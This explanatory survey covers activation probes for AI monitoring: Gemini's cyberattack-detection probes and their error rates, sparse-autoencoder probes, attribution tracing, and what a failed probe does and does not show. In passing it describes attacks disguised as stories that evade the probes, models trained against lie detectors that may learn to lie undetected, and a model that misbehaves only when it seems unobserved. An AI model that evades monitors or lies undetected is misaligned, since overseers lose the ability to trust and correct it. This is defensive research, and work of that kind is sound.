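Google DeepMind has deployed probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read activations that Gemini already computes for the user's prompt, so they use less than one ten-thousandth of the compute needed to classify the prompt with another language model.

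Researchers trained most of their Gemini probes only on prompts much shorter than the longest the model accepts, then tested them on prompts that could exceed 900,000 tokens. A standard linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a 90-token attack, which makes up 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, has almost no effect on the average. The probe they selected for further tests instead computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages as its score.

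| Classifier | Harmless coding prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 0.3% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so 2.64% isn't the probe's chance of being wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the rewritten attacks by disguising each harmful request as part of a story. Changing the probe's design solved most of the problem with long prompts but helped little with these attacks.

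When Kramár and colleagues sent Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, the two classifiers together had a lower error than either alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. They also trained each kind of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the version with the lowest validation error, but this typically helped much less than choosing a better design.

These probes don't depend on any claim about what Gemini believes or where it represents cyberattacks. The researchers could label prompts as harmful or harmless without looking inside the model, and measure errors directly.

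### Sparse autoencoder probes against plain ones

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether replacing raw activations with SAE latents makes probes more robust, using 113 datasets and mainly Gemma 2 9B. The idea is that a few interpretable latents should give a probe less opportunity to learn irrelevant patterns. For each dataset, the researchers found the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a linear probe to them. They compared these probes with five ordinary classifiers that used the raw activations.

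To test whether adding SAE probes to the baselines helps, they chose the best method for each dataset on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe won on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test performance. SAE probes also didn't help when data were scarce or unbalanced, and they did no better than ordinary linear probes when some labels were wrong.

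On eight datasets with altered test inputs, the SAE probes often generalised worse than plain linear ones. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A researcher who labelled the latent "living rooms" from English examples would not have known that it failed in French.

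The latents helped the team find faults in datasets. In a set of human- and AI-written texts, a latent for punctuation led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. However, they could also find this fault by looking at the tokens on which a plain probe scored highest. One latent beat the plain probe on mislabelled sentences in a grammar dataset, so SAEs may still be useful for checking training data.

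### Tracing what drives a probe

A more direct way to detect shortcuts is to trace which parts of the network produce the probe's score. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) do this in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* with a method they call *concept-targeted attribution*. They approximate the model's MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the SAE whose latents rebuild MLP outputs instead of a single activation vector. They then trace how these latents raise the probe's score $\theta^{T}x$, where $\theta$ is the probe's direction and $x$ the activation vector. Researchers normally trace how such latents raise the score of the model's next token instead.

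The result is a graph of the latents that matter most for the probe. They made a second graph for the next token, then removed the latents found in only one graph or in both. The table gives the results for two probes in Gemma 2 2B.

| Latents removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truth score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
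| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that a model encodes a concept and generates its output through separate circuits, but "partly separate" would be a fairer description, especially for truth. In the toxicity experiment, some latents affected the probe without affecting the next token. The method had selected those latents because they seemed to matter only to the probe, so the experiment mainly confirms that the selection worked. The latents shared by both circuits contribute even more to the toxicity score, and removing them eliminates 93% of the truth score. The test also checked only one token, so latents with no effect there might still have affected later ones.

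The graphs are more convincing as a check on what a probe has learned. Much of the toxicity probe's score came from two latents in the first layer that respond to slurs and swear words, which suggests that the probe mostly detects vocabulary. One of the main latents behind the truth probe responds to place names, and the training data included many statements about which country a city is in. This is a reason to doubt that the truth probe would work on medical advice.

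### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe gives little evidence that the information is absent, because the researcher may have used the wrong labels, layer, token or class of probe. In OthelloGPT, linear probes couldn't read discs as black or white, but they could read them as "mine" or "yours". A probe can also fail because it doesn't transfer to new data. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) checks for this by fitting a new probe to half of each test set and evaluating it on the other half. If the new probe works where the old one failed, the information was there but the old probe had not generalised. In Ying and colleagues' work, for example, probes trained on other kinds of truth barely beat guessing on sycophantic lies, while one trained on sycophantic lies had an AUC above 0.95.

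How much a probe's failure to find information should change a researcher's mind depends on how likely the probe was to find it if it was there. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model encodes a certain goal, and that the probe would report a goal 5% of the time even if there were none.

| Chance of finding the goal if the model encodes it | Probability that the model encodes it, after a failed search |
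|---|---|
| 99% | 1% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 5% | 50% |

The last row describes a goal that the probe cannot detect, so the probe's failure provides no evidence. A tacit goal could be like this. Dennett's chess program tended to bring its queen out early, although nothing in it represented that tendency. A probe trained to predict early queen moves might still succeed, for instance by reading how many moves each piece has available, but its success wouldn't show that the program stored a goal about its queen.

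Plans raise the same difficulty. A model could reach a distant outcome by choosing a sensible next step each time, without ever representing the whole sequence. It could also form a plan only after the token the researcher probed.

Researchers can estimate how often their probes would detect a goal by training models to have a known goal and searching for it with the same probes. If the probes find it, a later failure to find a goal in another model is stronger evidence that the goal is absent, although a deliberately trained goal may be easier to find than one that emerged on its own. Researchers can also probe for information that the model would need in order to act on a goal. A model that misbehaves only when its input suggests that it is unobserved must distinguish those situations from others, even if it represents the goal only tacitly. But a harmless model could make the same distinction,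 so behavioural tests are still necessary.

### When correlation is enough

For monitoring, the Gemini probes need only a reliable correlation with attacks. A probe that flags attacks accurately is useful whether it reads a unique encoding, one of many copies or a combination that the model never uses. Its builders can measure its errors on labelled examples and combine it with other checks.

The reply works as long as the correlation holds in use. Von Klinski and colleagues' characters broke it for several probes, even though no one was trying to evade the probes. A model update can also break it, and attackers look for inputs that do. If developers train a model to avoid being flagged by a probe, the model may become more honest or may learn to lie in ways the probe doesn't detect. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave studied this risk in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty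 or Evasion* (2025).

A direction that correlates with a property also may not be useful for controlling the model. Ying and colleagues pushed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along several truth directions and measured how strongly it preferred correct answers to incorrect ones. Directions specific to one kind of truth slightly strengthened the preference on average, while the general direction, which had worked well for detection, weakened it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that success at detecting deception did not match success at controlling it.

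A detector's good record cannot establish that a model never lies. If a probe catches all 300 lies in a test set, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that limit applies only to lies from the same source as the 300.
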